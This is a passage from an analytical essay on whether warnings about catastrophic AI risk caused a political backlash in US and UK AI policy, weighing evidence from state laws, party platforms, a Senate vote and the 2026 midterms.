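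Those who see a backlash can cite Vance's speech, in which he contrasted his position with the language of Bletchley, and the removal of "safety" from the names of two government institutes. Two days after Coxon resigned, the conservative site Townhall ran a sceptical article, *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026). More generally, Jacobson and colleagues find that bipartisan agreement on AI became harder after 2022. In a survey and case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, they found that early cooperation depended on AI having no settled place in party politics. Supporters of a bill could present it as a matter of insurance, for example, and avoid more divisive subjects such as policing, a tactic they call "subsystem shopping". This tactic became harder as legislators moved from studying AI to restricting it and lobbyists became better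 organised.

None of those causes depends on warnings of an AI takeover. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that had become law, so their cases may make the early period look more cooperative than it was. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. That complaint fits the order's provisions on bias and civil rights better than its rules on catastrophic risk. Britain likewise dropped bias from its institute's work but kept the work on dangerous capabilities. If there was a backlash against danger-focused framing, it seems to have harmed work on discrimination more than work on catastrophic risk.

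The backlash also had limits. The 99–1 vote came less than five months after Vance's speech, and Republican senators were among those pushing for AI bills in September 2026. The warnings seem to have drawn attention to bills that politicians were already writing, while elections and party leaders decided whether those bills advanced. Democrats did well in the midterms, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. If the new Congress passes a standard, comparing its wording with the September drafts will help show how much of it came from that autumn's alarm and how much from the election.
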